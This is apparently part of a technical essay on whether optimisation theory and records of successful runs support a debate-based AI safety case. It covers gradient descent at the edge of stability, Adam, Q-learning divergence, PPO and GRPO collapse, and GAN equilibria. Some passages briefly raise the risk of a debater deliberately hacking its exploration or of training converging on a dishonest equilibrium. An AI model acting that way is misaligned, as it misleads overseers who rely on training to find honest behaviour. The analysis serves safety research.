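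The central flow's fit gets worse as the step size grows, and it tends to be worse for cross-entropy, the loss that language models usually train on, than for squared error. Kinks in the network's functions also hurt the fit. The derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training without momentum. The most important discrepancy for a safety argument is that gradient descent with very large step sizes sometimes diverges in the middle of a run, whereas the central flow never does. The flow therefore describes only runs that don't diverge, and it can't predict whether a given run will.

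### The theory in 2026

Berthier looked for a setting where the central flow is exact and found one in valleys with very steep walls. If the floor is $\varepsilon$ times as steep as the walls, the parameters bounce at every step, the sharpness cycles in roughly $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ steps, and the drift along the floor takes roughly $1/\varepsilon$ steps. For $\varepsilon=0.0001$, that is 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. Because the three speeds are so different, one can average over the faster motions, and only the central flow is left as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. The derivation matches terms of the same size without bounding the error, so Berthier presents the results as well-supported conjectures rather than theorems.

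The same paper contains a case where the prediction fails. In the valley example, the small term $-0.01x$ keeps the parameters slightly off the middle. Berthier removed this term from a fuller version of the example, and $x$ shrank to almost nothing before $s$ reached the limit. Bouncing then took a long time to build up while $s$ kept rising, and the eventual correction was so large that the run diverged. Berthier conjectures that some such disturbance, even rounding errors, is necessary for the central flow to hold. Real training has plenty of these disturbances, so this may rarely matter, but no theorem about the central flow yet states this as a condition.

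Two rival models average over less than the central flow does. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, treat two consecutive settings of the parameters as the ends of a rod and follow its midpoint and length. They prove that the model has the correct threshold of $2/\eta$ and that it settles down in a simple loss with a fourth-power term. On real networks it did better than the central flow in one case and worse in two, and the comparison began only after the turbulent start of the edge of stability. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, uses three equations, for the centre, direction and size of the bounces. The equations also reproduce the turbulent start, and the sharpness settles at $2/\eta$ without being constrained to.

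Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, then derived both flows from a single function of two parameter settings, which Litman had introduced earlier that year:

$$A(w,w')=L(w)+L(w')-\frac{1}{2\eta}\|w-w'\|^2$$

Rod Flow's stationary points are exactly the points where gradient descent either stays still or alternates forever between two parameter settings. Rod Flow averages only over single bounces, while the central flow also averages over the cycles in sharpness, so the two can disagree at a given moment and both be right. The new derivation also fixed an error in the original Rod Flow that kept it from following a training run into the edge of stability.

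The proofs so far cover either special functions or a short stretch of training on general losses. Accounts of a complete training run on a realistic network rely on experiments. All of these theories also require networks to get sharper during training, and no one has fully explained why they do.

### Adam and its counterexample

Most developers of large models use Adam or its close relative AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of the squared slopes for each parameter and divides each step by its square root, so that parameters with small slopes don't get left behind:

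$$v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

Here $g_t$ is the current slope and $m_t$ is a running average of the slopes themselves, with its own setting $\beta_1$. $\beta_2$ is usually 0.999, which averages over roughly the last thousand steps.

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published Adam in 2014 with a convergence proof. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2018), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, showed that the proof was wrong and the theorem false. Their simplest counterexample has one parameter $w$ between −1 and 1 and a loss that cycles through three functions, for example $3w$, $-w$ and $-w$. These can be thought of as three batches of data. Their sum is $w$, so the best solution is $w=-1$.

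Suppose Adam runs with $\beta_2=0.1$ and no averaging of the slopes. After a few cycles, the slope of 3 moves $w$ down by 1.05 step sizes, and the two slopes of −1 move it up by 0.76 and 0.97. Each cycle therefore moves $w$ 0.68 step sizes in the wrong direction, and $w$ ends up near 1, the worst point available. The large slope is the informative one, but it enters the running average of squared slopes immediately and so shrinks its own step. By the time the small slopes arrive, its contribution to that average has mostly decayed, so it shrinks their steps less.

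A $\beta_2$ of 0.1 is unrealistically low, but the paper's general theorem covers every fixed choice with $\beta_1<\sqrt{\beta_2}$, including the usual ones. With a higher $\beta_2$, the counterexample only needs the large slope to occur less often. For $\beta_2=0.99$, the paper used a slope of 1,010 once in 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and Adam again went to the wrong end. The paper also proposed AMSGrad, a variant that divides by the largest running average so far and has a convergence guarantee, but most practitioners kept using Adam.

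Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) defended the use of Adam in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification on Update Rules*. The counterexample is constructed by fixing Adam's settings and then picking a problem on which they fail, whereas practitioners pick settings for a problem they already have. Even if every setting fails on some problem, every problem may still have a setting that works. In the cycle of three, for example, the running average hardly changes within a cycle when $\beta_2=0.999$, so all three steps get nearly the same divisor and $w$ moves about 0.52 step sizes per cycle in the right direction.

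Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that, for a given problem with a fixed number of batches, Adam gets close to stationary points if $\beta_2$ is near enough to 1 and $\beta_1<\sqrt{\beta_2}$. How close it gets depends on how much the gradients differ between batches. They also showed that Adam can diverge to infinity if $\beta_2$ is too small. These results support tuning, but they give no guarantee for any particular run, because the required value of $\beta_2$ depends on the problem and nobody calculates it for a large model.

 

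Later work found that Adam can converge to a slightly wrong point. Dereich and Jentzen (2024), in *Convergence Rates for the Adam Optimizer*, proved convergence for a class of problems that includes simple random quadratics. The limit is typically a zero of a function they call the Adam vector field, rather than a zero of the gradient. As in the counterexample, this happens because a rare large gradient shrinks its own step. The shift should usually be small when $\beta_2$ is near 1.

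Adam also trains at its own edge of stability. In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found that the sharpness, after allowing for Adam's rescaling, settles near $38/\eta$ when $\beta_1$ is 0.9. The central-flow paper uses RMSProp, which is Adam without the averaging of slopes, to explain part of why such methods work so well. When Cohen and colleagues removed the push towards lower curvature from the flow, it moved into sharper regions, took smaller steps and trained more slowly. In their unifying paper, Regis and Chewi also derive central flows for Adam and AdamW. On a small network, the AdamW flow settles at the correct sharpness and follows the real run better than a model without bouncing. These results are for full-batch training, so they leave out the batch-to-batch differences that the counterexample depends on.

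### A flat loss with moving parameters

Convergence theorems for non-convex losses usually guarantee a small gradient. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li, Sra and Jadbabaie (2022) checked whether large networks reach one. They trained ResNet-101, an image network, on the ImageNet photographs and Transformer-XL, a language model, on Wikipedia text. In both cases the training loss levelled off, which is the usual practical sign of convergence, but the gradient stayed well away from zero, so the runs hadn't converged in the sense the theorems use.

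The paper offers a different sense of convergence, in which the parameters can keep moving while the share of time they spend in each region stops changing. The average loss is then flat, just as the air in a closed room has a steady pressure although every molecule keeps moving. Zhang, Li and colleagues proved that the distribution of the parameters approaches such a steady state, at least approximately.

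The edge of stability may explain some of the gradient. In the full-batch experiments with central flows, the gradient was much larger at the actual parameters than on the smoothed path, because most of it pointed across the valley and cancelled out over time. A large gradient at the end of a run may be harmless. But a flat loss curve is still weak evidence for the convergence claim in the debate safety case, because the loss can be flat even when small changes to the policy along the gradient would improve it.

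### Convex theory and learning-rate schedules

Developers usually change the step size, or learning rate, during a training run. A common schedule holds it constant for most of the run and then lowers it linearly to zero, and the loss drops noticeably during this cooldown. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling for Large Model Training* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) shows that a bound from convex theory drops in the same way. The loss of a language model is far from convex, so there was no reason to expect this match.

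The simplest bound of this type limits the loss, above its minimum, at the average of the iterates:

$$\frac{D^2+G^2\sum_t\eta_t^2}{2\sum_t\eta_t}$$

$D$ is the distance from the start to the solution, $G$ is the largest slope and $\eta_t$ is the step size at step $t$. Small steps cover the distance too slowly and large ones keep overshooting. Schaipp and colleagues use a version of the bound for the last iterate, which has an extra term that depends heavily on the step sizes near the end of training.

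Gradient descent on the loss $|w|$ shows why a cooldown helps. The slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, so with a constant step size of 0.1 the parameter can jump between 0.05 and −0.05 forever, leaving the loss at 0.05. If the next nine steps have sizes 0.09, 0.08 and so on down to 0.01, the parameter goes from 0.05 to −0.04, 0.04, −0.03, 0.03, −0.02, 0.02, −0.01, 0.01 and finally 0, where the loss is also 0.

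Schaipp and colleagues also used the bound to set the learning rate when extending a finished run and to transfer a good learning rate from one schedule to another. Both uses improved the training of language models with 124 million and 210 million parameters. This is good evidence that the bound captures something real about these runs, even though its main assumption, convexity, is false for them. The bound matches the shape of the loss curves, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on a language model's loss because it applies only to convex losses.

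### Nesterov's method

In 1983 Yurii Nesterov published a faster version of gradient descent that adds some of the previous movement to each step. The method has always had a guarantee for smooth convex losses. If the curvature is at most 100 and the starting point is at distance 1 from a solution, the standard bounds guarantee that after 10,000 steps gradient descent is within 0.005 of the lowest loss and Nesterov's method is within 0.000002.

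The guarantee covered only the loss. If many parameter settings share the lowest loss, the parameters might in principle drift forever without settling on one. Nobody knew whether this could happen until October 2025, when Jang and Ryu proved that the parameters always approach a single solution. Their paper, *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, describes how ChatGPT helped them find the proof. People had by then used the method for 42 years, and the result changed nothing for them because they wanted a low loss, which an earlier theorem already guaranteed.

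### Why trusting the record worked

The argument from successful runs worked well in all of these cases. Engineers were right to use step sizes above the limit, unmodified Adam and cooldowns long before anyone could explain them. It helped a great deal that they could measure what they wanted, a low loss. They could compute the loss for each run, so they never had to infer its success from that of other runs. When a run diverged, they saw it and could restart with other settings.

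The later explanations are more useful than the same number of additional good runs. They predicted a sharpness of $2/\eta$, the size of the bounces and a drop in the loss during cooldown, and any of these predictions could have been wrong. They also give some idea of when to expect trouble, such as when $\beta_2$ is too low for the problem. A developer who understands the mechanism has reason to think that the next run will behave like the last one if the conditions are similar.

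Very little of this carries over to debate training. Cohen and colleagues point out that the central flow treats the loss as a black box, so it predicts how the parameters move across a given loss but not what the network learns on the way. It would follow a run towards a dishonest strategy as accurately as one towards an honest strategy if both lowered the loss equally well. All of these results also concern a single learner with a fixed objective. In debate, each side's objective changes whenever the other side learns, and there may be no fixed region of low loss to settle in.

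## Reinforcement learning methods that can diverge but usually do not

Many reinforcement learning methods train a network to predict future reward and use the network's own predictions as part of the training target, so the target changes with every update even when there is only one learner. Researchers have known since the 1990s that the predictions can then grow without limit, though in practice they rarely do.

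### The deadly triad

The value of a state is the expected total reward for following a policy from that state onward. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, such as 0.99. An agent with accurate values for its actions only has to pick the action with the highest value. Q-learning is the classic algorithm for learning these action values from experience.

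Large-scale Q-learning combines bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy learning. Bootstrapping means updating one estimate using another. After a chess move, for example, the agent moves its estimate for the old position towards its estimate for the new one, without waiting for the game to end. Function approximation means using a single set of parameters to produce the estimates for all states, since chess has far too many positions for a table. Changing the estimate for one position then changes the estimates for others. Off-policy learning means learning about one policy from data that another policy collected, such as a store of old games.

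Q-learning with a table of values is guaranteed to find the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink suitably (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019, *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*). In 1995 Leemon Baird constructed a small problem on which Q-learning diverges with linear function approximation, where each value is a weighted sum of fixed features. Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022) point out in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* that Baird's example has as many weights as state-action pairs. Q-learning can therefore diverge even when the weights could represent every value exactly.

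Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the deadly triad. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), TD-Gammon, a successful backgammon program from the early 1990s, avoided the triad because it learned only about the policy that was generating its games. The survey's claim that any two of the three ingredients are safe together is too strong for neural networks. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) show in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* that a network's nonlinearity can separately make training unstable, even without off-policy data.

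### A two-state example

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published a simple case of divergence in 1997. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 usually leads back to itself. There are no rewards, so the true value of both states is zero. The approximator has one weight $w$ and estimates the two values as $w$ and $2w$, so $w=0$ gives both values exactly.

Suppose training only updates the estimate for state 1. Its target is the discounted estimate for state 2, which is $2\gamma w$, so with step size $\eta$ the weight changes by

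$$\Delta w=\eta\,(2\gamma-1)\,w$$

Whenever $\gamma$ is above 1/2, this update moves $w$ away from zero. Take $\gamma=0.9$, a step size of 0.1 and $w=1$. The estimates are 1 and 2, and the target for state 1 is 1.8. The update raises $w$ to 1.08, which also raises the estimate for state 2 to 2.16 and the target to 1.94, so the gap between state 1's estimate and its target grows from 0.8 to 0.86. After 100 updates $w$ is about 2,200. With $\gamma=0.4$ it would be 0.13 and still shrinking toward zero.

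Updating state 2 would correct the error. If state 2 always led back to itself, each update of state 2 would lower $w$ by 4%, while each update of state 1 raises it by 8%. As a result, $w$ grows if the data contain both states equally often, but shrinks if the agent learns from its own experience, because the agent then visits state 2 many times for every visit to state 1.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) found that adding one parameter can stop the estimates in the example from diverging. They estimate the values of states 1 and 2 as $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$, where $u$ starts at zero and is trained along with $w$. With equal updates, $\gamma=0.9$ and small steps, $w$ grows at first, which pushes $u$ up towards 3. Once $u$ passes about 2.35, $w$ starts to shrink, and both values go to zero. This happens because a larger $u$ brings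 the ratio of the two estimates closer to 1. At $u=3$, the estimate for state 2 is only 1.25 times the estimate for state 1, so raising the estimate for state 1 no longer raises the estimate for state 2 by twice as much.

### Atari games

Real networks have far more than one extra parameter, so they may recover in the same way. DQN, the deep Q-network that learned to play many Atari games in the 2010s, combines all three parts of the triad and still works. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how close such systems come to diverging. They ran 336 settings of DQN and its variants three times each on 57 Atari games, for a total of 57,456 runs. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, which was long enough to study the learning but too short to reach the best scores.

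In the experiments in "Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad" (van Hasselt et al., 2018), rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed $1+0.99+0.99^2+\dots=100$ in magnitude. The paper calls estimates beyond this limit soft divergence.

No run diverged without limit, but 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning had soft divergence at some point. Estimates often rose sharply to over a million and then usually fell back below 100, as in the two-state example with the extra parameter.

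The triad still mattered, because strengthening two of its parts made soft divergence more common. These are the rates for plain Q-learning:

| What the team varied | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| Number of real rewards added up before bootstrapping | 94% with one, 21% with ten |
| Preference for replaying surprising experiences, which makes the data more off-policy | 52% with none, 77% with the strongest |
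| Size of the network | 53% for small networks, 67% for larger ones |

The last row contradicts the paper's hypothesis that larger networks would diverge less because they would behave more like a table, which can't diverge. Larger networks still played better.

The update rule also had a large effect on how often soft divergence occurred. Plain Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates. Double Q-learning uses one network to choose the action and another to estimate that action's value, and its rate of soft divergence was only about 10%. Part of the benefit came from the second network, called the target network, which is a copy of the first that stays frozen for thousands of steps so that the target doesn't change with every update.

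None of the 57,456 runs diverged to infinity, but many still failed to play well, since runs with soft divergence mostly played worse. Some agents with values around 1,000 played reasonably well because their estimates, though far too high, still ranked the actions in roughly the right order. So a developer can't infer good play from the absence of divergence, or bad play from impossible values, and has to measure the score itself, which is easy on Atari.

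### Which fixes have proofs

Most of the popular fixes came long before the proofs. The target network, for example, does not always prevent divergence on its own. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that the original two-state example still diverges with a target network, only more slowly. Chen and colleagues give another two-state example. If each frozen copy fits its targets exactly, the single weight goes from $\theta$ to $1+1.2\gamma\theta$ with every new copy. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a starting weight of zero, the estimate for the best action after 50 copies is about 2,300, while its true value is 40.

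A target network provably works when combined with truncation, which caps target values at the largest value the task allows. The theorem covers linear function approximation and data from an exploration policy that tries every action. It bounds the remaining error by the approximator's error divided by $1-\gamma$, so a discount factor of 0.99 can multiply the approximator's error by 100. At that discount factor, it also requires a step size below one millionth. The theorem doesn't quite describe DQN, the algorithm that made target networks famous, because DQN truncates the whole error rather than the target value.

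Another way to guarantee convergence is to add a penalty on large weights. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proves that linear Q-learning converges with a target network, such a penalty and a limit on the size of the weights. But the penalty changes what the algorithm converges to. Chen and colleagues object that it effectively lowers the discount factor, so the algorithm solves a more short-sighted problem and misses the true values even when a table stores a separate value for each state and action.

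Proofs for neural networks are harder. Achiam and colleagues derived a condition that guarantees a single Q-learning update will bring all the estimates closer to the truth. At a discount factor of 0.99, this condition requires that the updates for all other states and actions together affect an estimate only about 0.5% as much as its own update does. A network that met the condition would hardly generalise, and generalisation is the reason for using a network. They call the condition extremely restrictive and doubt that it can explain why these methods succeed.

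Gallici and colleagues proved convergence for a simple kind of network with a weight penalty and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size. The proof assumes that step sizes shrink and parameters stay within a bounded region. The theorem guarantees only that the parameters converge to a point where the average update is zero, and the value estimates there can still be wrong. The resulting algorithm, PQN, needs neither a target network nor a store of old data. It converged on Baird's counterexample, and on Atari it was competitive with more complex methods and up to 50 times faster than standard DQN.

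### Bounded values and wrong solutions

Sean Meyn proved in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (2023) that the weights of unmodified linear Q-learning stay bounded if the agent sometimes acts at random and otherwise favours actions with high estimates, as long as the strength of this preference doesn't grow with the size of the weights. Researchers had believed for decades that the algorithm was unsafe. In *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (2025), Liu, Xie and Zhang added a rate at which the weights approach the bounded region. They also ran the unmodified algorithm on Baird's counterexample, and the weights stayed bounded in all ten runs. Baird's original agent had collected its data with a fixed policy, so the divergence depended on how the agent explored as well as on the update rule. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement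 Learning* (2025) gives further convergence results for the same kind of exploration and conjectures that similar policies would also be stable.

Q-learning can stay bounded and still converge to a wrong solution. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) describes a problem with two states, two actions and two weights, where one setting of the weights gives exactly the right values. Q-learning with Meyn's exploration has two stable solutions on this problem, one right and one wrong. In 500 runs from a starting point chosen to make both outcomes common, roughly half went to each. From one of the states, the policy from the wrong solution has a long-run cost of about 6.6, compared with 2.9 for the best policy.

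A learning curve from either half would look like successful training. Mehta and Meyn suggest training many times and keeping the policy with the lowest measured cost. This is sensible when one can measure the cost. If a debate had two stable equilibria, one honest and one dishonest, a developer could also run it 500 times but wouldn't know which runs to keep.

*A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) gives a condition that can rule out such cases. In its analysis, every step multiplies the difference between two sets of weights by one matrix from a known family. If even the worst sequence of these matrices shrinks the difference in the long run, there is exactly one solution and the averaged algorithm converges to it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a real run may never produce the worst sequence. Lee and Lim also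 warn against borrowing theorems from similar algorithms. In one example, Q-learning reaches the solution in a single step, while a closely related method with the same solution overshoots by a factor of four every time.

A general guarantee may not exist. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 result that finding the best policy is NP-hard even when the true values are linear in the given features. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can solve every such problem, even if Q-learning does well on the ones people care about.

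### TRPO's theorem and PPO's practice

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely if they did better than average. The difficulty is that the data come from the old policy and say less and less about the new one as it changes. John Schulman and colleagues dealt with this in 2015 with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which they derived from a guarantee:

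$$J(\pi')\;\ge\; L_\pi(\pi')-\frac{4\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D(\pi,\pi')$$

$J$ is the true expected reward, and $L_\pi$ is the prediction for the new policy $\pi'$ from the old policy's data. $\epsilon$ is the largest amount by which any action does better or worse than the old policy's average. $D$ is the largest change in the policy at any state, measured as KL divergence. If the new policy equals the old one, the lower bound on $J(\pi')$ equals the old policy's reward. Any change that raises the bound therefore improves the policy, and an algorithm that maximises the bound at every round never makes the policy worse.

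With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=1$, the fraction in the penalty is 39,600. The TRPO experiments allowed an average KL divergence of 0.01 per update. At that divergence, the penalty is at least 396 and the predicted gain is at most 100, so the theorem does not guarantee that the update helps. Keeping the guarantee would require much smaller steps, and TRPO replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the average KL divergence.

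Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), published in 2017, departs further from the theorem. Its training objective gives no extra credit for changing an action's probability beyond a limit, usually 20%. If the old policy chose an action 10% of the time, raising this above 12% brings no further gain. But nothing pulls the probability back if updates for other states carry it past the limit. PPO became the standard method, including for game-playing systems, although Gallici and colleagues note that it has no convergence proof for neural networks and needs extensive tuning and extra tricks.

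*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined whether PPO works for the reasons people usually give. It focused on details of the code that papers barely mention, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. On a simulated walking task, PPO scored about 3,300 and TRPO about 2,800. Removing these details lowered PPO's score to about 2,700, and adding them to TRPO raised its score to about 3,050. Most of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from these details, and PPO did about as well without clipping as long as it kept them. The probabilities also regularly went past the limit that clipping is supposed to impose.

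In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues compared the gradient estimates these algorithms use against much more accurate ones. With the then-common 2,000 or so steps of experience per update, the two sets of estimates were often only weakly correlated. The value network, which should reduce noise in the gradient estimates, fitted its training targets well but not the true values.

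The agents learned to walk anyway. These results mean that TRPO's theorem is no evidence that a PPO run will improve steadily, though they don't count against using PPO.

### Collapse in language-model training

Developers now use descendants of PPO to train language models on mathematics, programming and search. Often a program checks each answer, for example by running a unit test, so training doesn't require a learned reward model. One popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question, scores them and compares each score with the group's average. GRPO has no value network and therefore doesn't bootstrap, so the deadly triad doesn't arise in its classic form, but runs can still collapse in other ways.

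GRPO computes each answer's weight by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the spread of the group's scores. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a question 90% of the time gets all eight right in 43% of groups, and one that solves it 1% of the time gets all eight wrong in 92%. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a measure of how often this happens and a fix that adds artificial reward samples to such groups. The fix cut the collapse rate by 58–63% and improved accuracy in models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. This matters for the debate safety case because a reward curve can go flat when the learning signal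 has vanished. Further training then brings the diminishing returns that the sketch requires as evidence of convergence, even though better strategies may exist.

A second kind is entropy collapse. Entropy measures how varied a model's choices are, and when it falls too low the model keeps giving the same answer and stops exploring. Verma (2026) describes many such failures in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training runs on one or a few GPUs. In the first version of a search agent, entropy collapsed at step 30, and in the next two it exploded. The fourth version used Clip-Higher, which raises PPO's upper limit on probability increases so that rare words can become common faster. (Under the usual limit, a word with a probability of 1% can only rise to 1.2%, while one at 80% can rise to 96%.) That wasn't enough, so the fifth version added Clip-Cov, which holds back updates to the few words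 that reduce entropy most, and the entropy settled into a damped oscillation.

Stable runs didn't always learn. After a catastrophic collapse on a benchmark of software bugs, Verma needed several more versions to get a stable run, and it still didn't learn. In another case, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Published papers rarely describe such runs, and Verma says the field's published record consists of the small fraction of runs that worked.

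The reward itself can also cause a collapse. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) examines training that rewards short reasoning to save computation. It defines a run as collapsed if its reasoning becomes very short (under 500 tokens on one mathematics benchmark) and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. Every run that penalised long wrong answers collapsed, even at the smallest penalty tested. A run that rewarded brevity only in correct answers stayed stable, but the same configuration collapsed halfway through when it started from a different initialisation, so the first run alone would have made the method look safe.

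Some collapses come only after a long period of good results. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) report in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that all the standard methods they compared eventually collapsed on AIME26, a set of competition mathematics problems. They used prompts to test whether the models had merely dropped bad strategies, and found that distinct ways of reasoning had become increasingly hard to elicit. Their fix, Mesh Learning, keeps several strategies in use so that none dominates the updates. It remained stable on two model families and raised accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points.

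*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss of variety to the training objective. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 50% of the time, another correct answer 30% of the time and a wrong answer the rest of the time. A basic policy gradient raises the score of the first answer by 0.10 and of the second by 0.06 because the first comes up more often, so the gap widens even though both answers are equally good. To fix this, the paper proposes scaling the reward by the inverse of an answer's probability.

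Theory and trial and error both contributed to these fixes. Clip-Cov came from an equation for how entropy changes during training, and Huang and colleagues developed a theoretical account of late collapse along with their method. GSPO, another successor of GRPO, compares the old and new probabilities of whole answers, because GRPO's word-by-word comparison is fragile in models that send each word to a few of many sub-networks. But the reward for brevity in correct answers came only from trying different penalties, and Verma needed five versions to find settings that kept the search agent stable. None of these explanations guarantees that the next run won't collapse in some new way.

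These collapses also weaken the debate safety case's claim that training would miss the equilibrium mainly through exploration hacking. Huang and colleagues' models lost access to useful strategies through ordinary training and showed no sign of avoiding them on purpose. So even with a convincing argument that a debater isn't hacking its exploration, it might still explore too little to find the honest strategy.

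## GANs: good images without the predicted equilibrium

The generative adversarial network (GAN), a 2014 method for producing realistic images, sets two networks against each other, as debate training does. GANs are a useful precedent for the debate safety case because their theory also concerns an equilibrium that training then has to reach. GANs produced excellent images, but researchers who checked usually found that the trained networks were not at the equilibrium.

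### The original theory

A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which looks at an image and outputs the probability that it is real. Half the discriminator's images come from the training data and half from the generator. Training rewards the discriminator for telling them apart and the generator for fooling it. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the two to police and counterfeiters and wrote the game as

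$$\min_G\max_D\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{data}}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\big[\log(1-D(x))\big]$$

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_G(x))$. If some kind of image is three times as common in the data as in the generator's output, the discriminator gives it a 75% chance of being real. Against this discriminator, the generator's loss reaches its minimum, $-\log 4$, only when the generator produces every kind of image exactly as often as it occurs in the data. The discriminator then outputs 50% for everything. Neither network can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

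Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training converges to this point, but under conditions that real training doesn't meet. The networks need enough capacity to represent any distribution, the discriminator has to reach its optimum before every generator update, and the updates have to change the generator's distribution directly. Real training changes the parameters of a network with limited capacity, and in their experiments the discriminator took one step per generator step. They acknowledge that such networks lack theoretical guarantees but justify using them by their excellent performance in practice, an early version of the argument from successful runs.

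Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) reported that there was still no theoretical argument that GANs with deep networks should or should not converge. Many seemed to oscillate, moving from one kind of sample to another without settling. A common failure was mode collapse, where the generator produces only a few kinds of image, such as several views of the same dog.

### The Dirac-GAN

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces the game to one parameter per player. The real data are a single point, 0. The generator also outputs a single point, $\theta$, so $\theta=0$ reproduces the data. The discriminator gives a point $x$ the score $\psi x$, where a positive score means "fake". The only equilibrium is $\theta=\psi=0$.

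In the simplest version the loss is $\theta\psi$, which the generator lowers and the discriminator raises. If both take a gradient step at the same time, the updates are

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\psi_t,\qquad \psi_{t+1}=\psi_t+\eta\,\theta_t$$

With a step size of 0.5 and a start at $\theta=1$, $\psi=0$, the pair $(\theta,\psi)$ goes to (1, 0.5), (0.75, 1), (0.25, 1.375) and (−0.44, 1.5). The generator passes the correct value, $\theta=0$, on the fourth step, but by then the discriminator's slope is steep and pushes it further out on the other side. The slope then reverses, and the generator overshoots from the left by a little more. After 24 steps the pair is 14.6 times as far from the equilibrium as at the start.

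Each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, which is above 1 for every step size $\eta$, so smaller steps only slow the outward spiral. With a step size of 0.1, the distance grows by 64% in 100 steps. With 0.01, the same growth takes about 10,000 steps.

In general, how the players move near an equilibrium depends on the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how both players' gradients change there. A negative real part means that the players approach the equilibrium, and an imaginary part means that they circle around it. Here the eigenvalues are $\pm i$, with no real part, so with infinitely small steps the players would circle forever. The players also circle under the usual GAN loss, where the eigenvalues are $\pm i/2$. If the players take turns instead of moving simultaneously, they stay in a loop of roughly constant size but still don't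 converge.

A penalty of $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ on the discriminator's slope fixes the problem. The discriminator's update becomes $\psi_{t+1}=\psi_t+\eta(\theta_t-\gamma\psi_t)$. With $\gamma=1$ and the same start and step size as before, $\theta$ is −0.42 after six steps, 0.18 after twelve and 0.03 after 24. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) achieves local convergence on the same example with a different penalty, which pulls the generator towards a running average of its own past parameters.

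### Which variants converge locally

Local convergence means that training reaches the equilibrium if it starts close enough and takes small enough steps. Mescheder and colleagues sorted the popular GAN variants by whether they always converge locally, which depends on the shape of the data. Convergence is easier to prove when the data and the generator's output are spread through the whole space of possible pixel values. But photographs probably occupy something like a thin surface in that space, because almost any random change to the pixels gives an image that no camera would take. The Dirac-GAN is an extreme case, with all its data at one point.

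| Variant | What it adds | Converges locally on spread-out data | Converges locally on a thin surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | nothing | yes | no |
| WGAN | a limit on the discriminator's slope | no | no |
| WGAN-GP | a penalty that pushes the slope towards 1 | no | no |
| DRAGAN | a similar penalty, close to real images | yes | no |
| Instance noise | random noise on real and fake images | yes | yes |
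| Consensus optimisation | a penalty on both players' gradients | yes | yes |
| Zero-centred gradient penalties | a penalty that pushes the slope towards 0 on real images (R1), fake images (R2) or both | yes | yes |

A "no" means that a counterexample exists. The WGAN counterexample assumes a fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update, which is how people usually train WGANs. A "yes" for R1 or R2 assumes that some generator setting reproduces the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from it.

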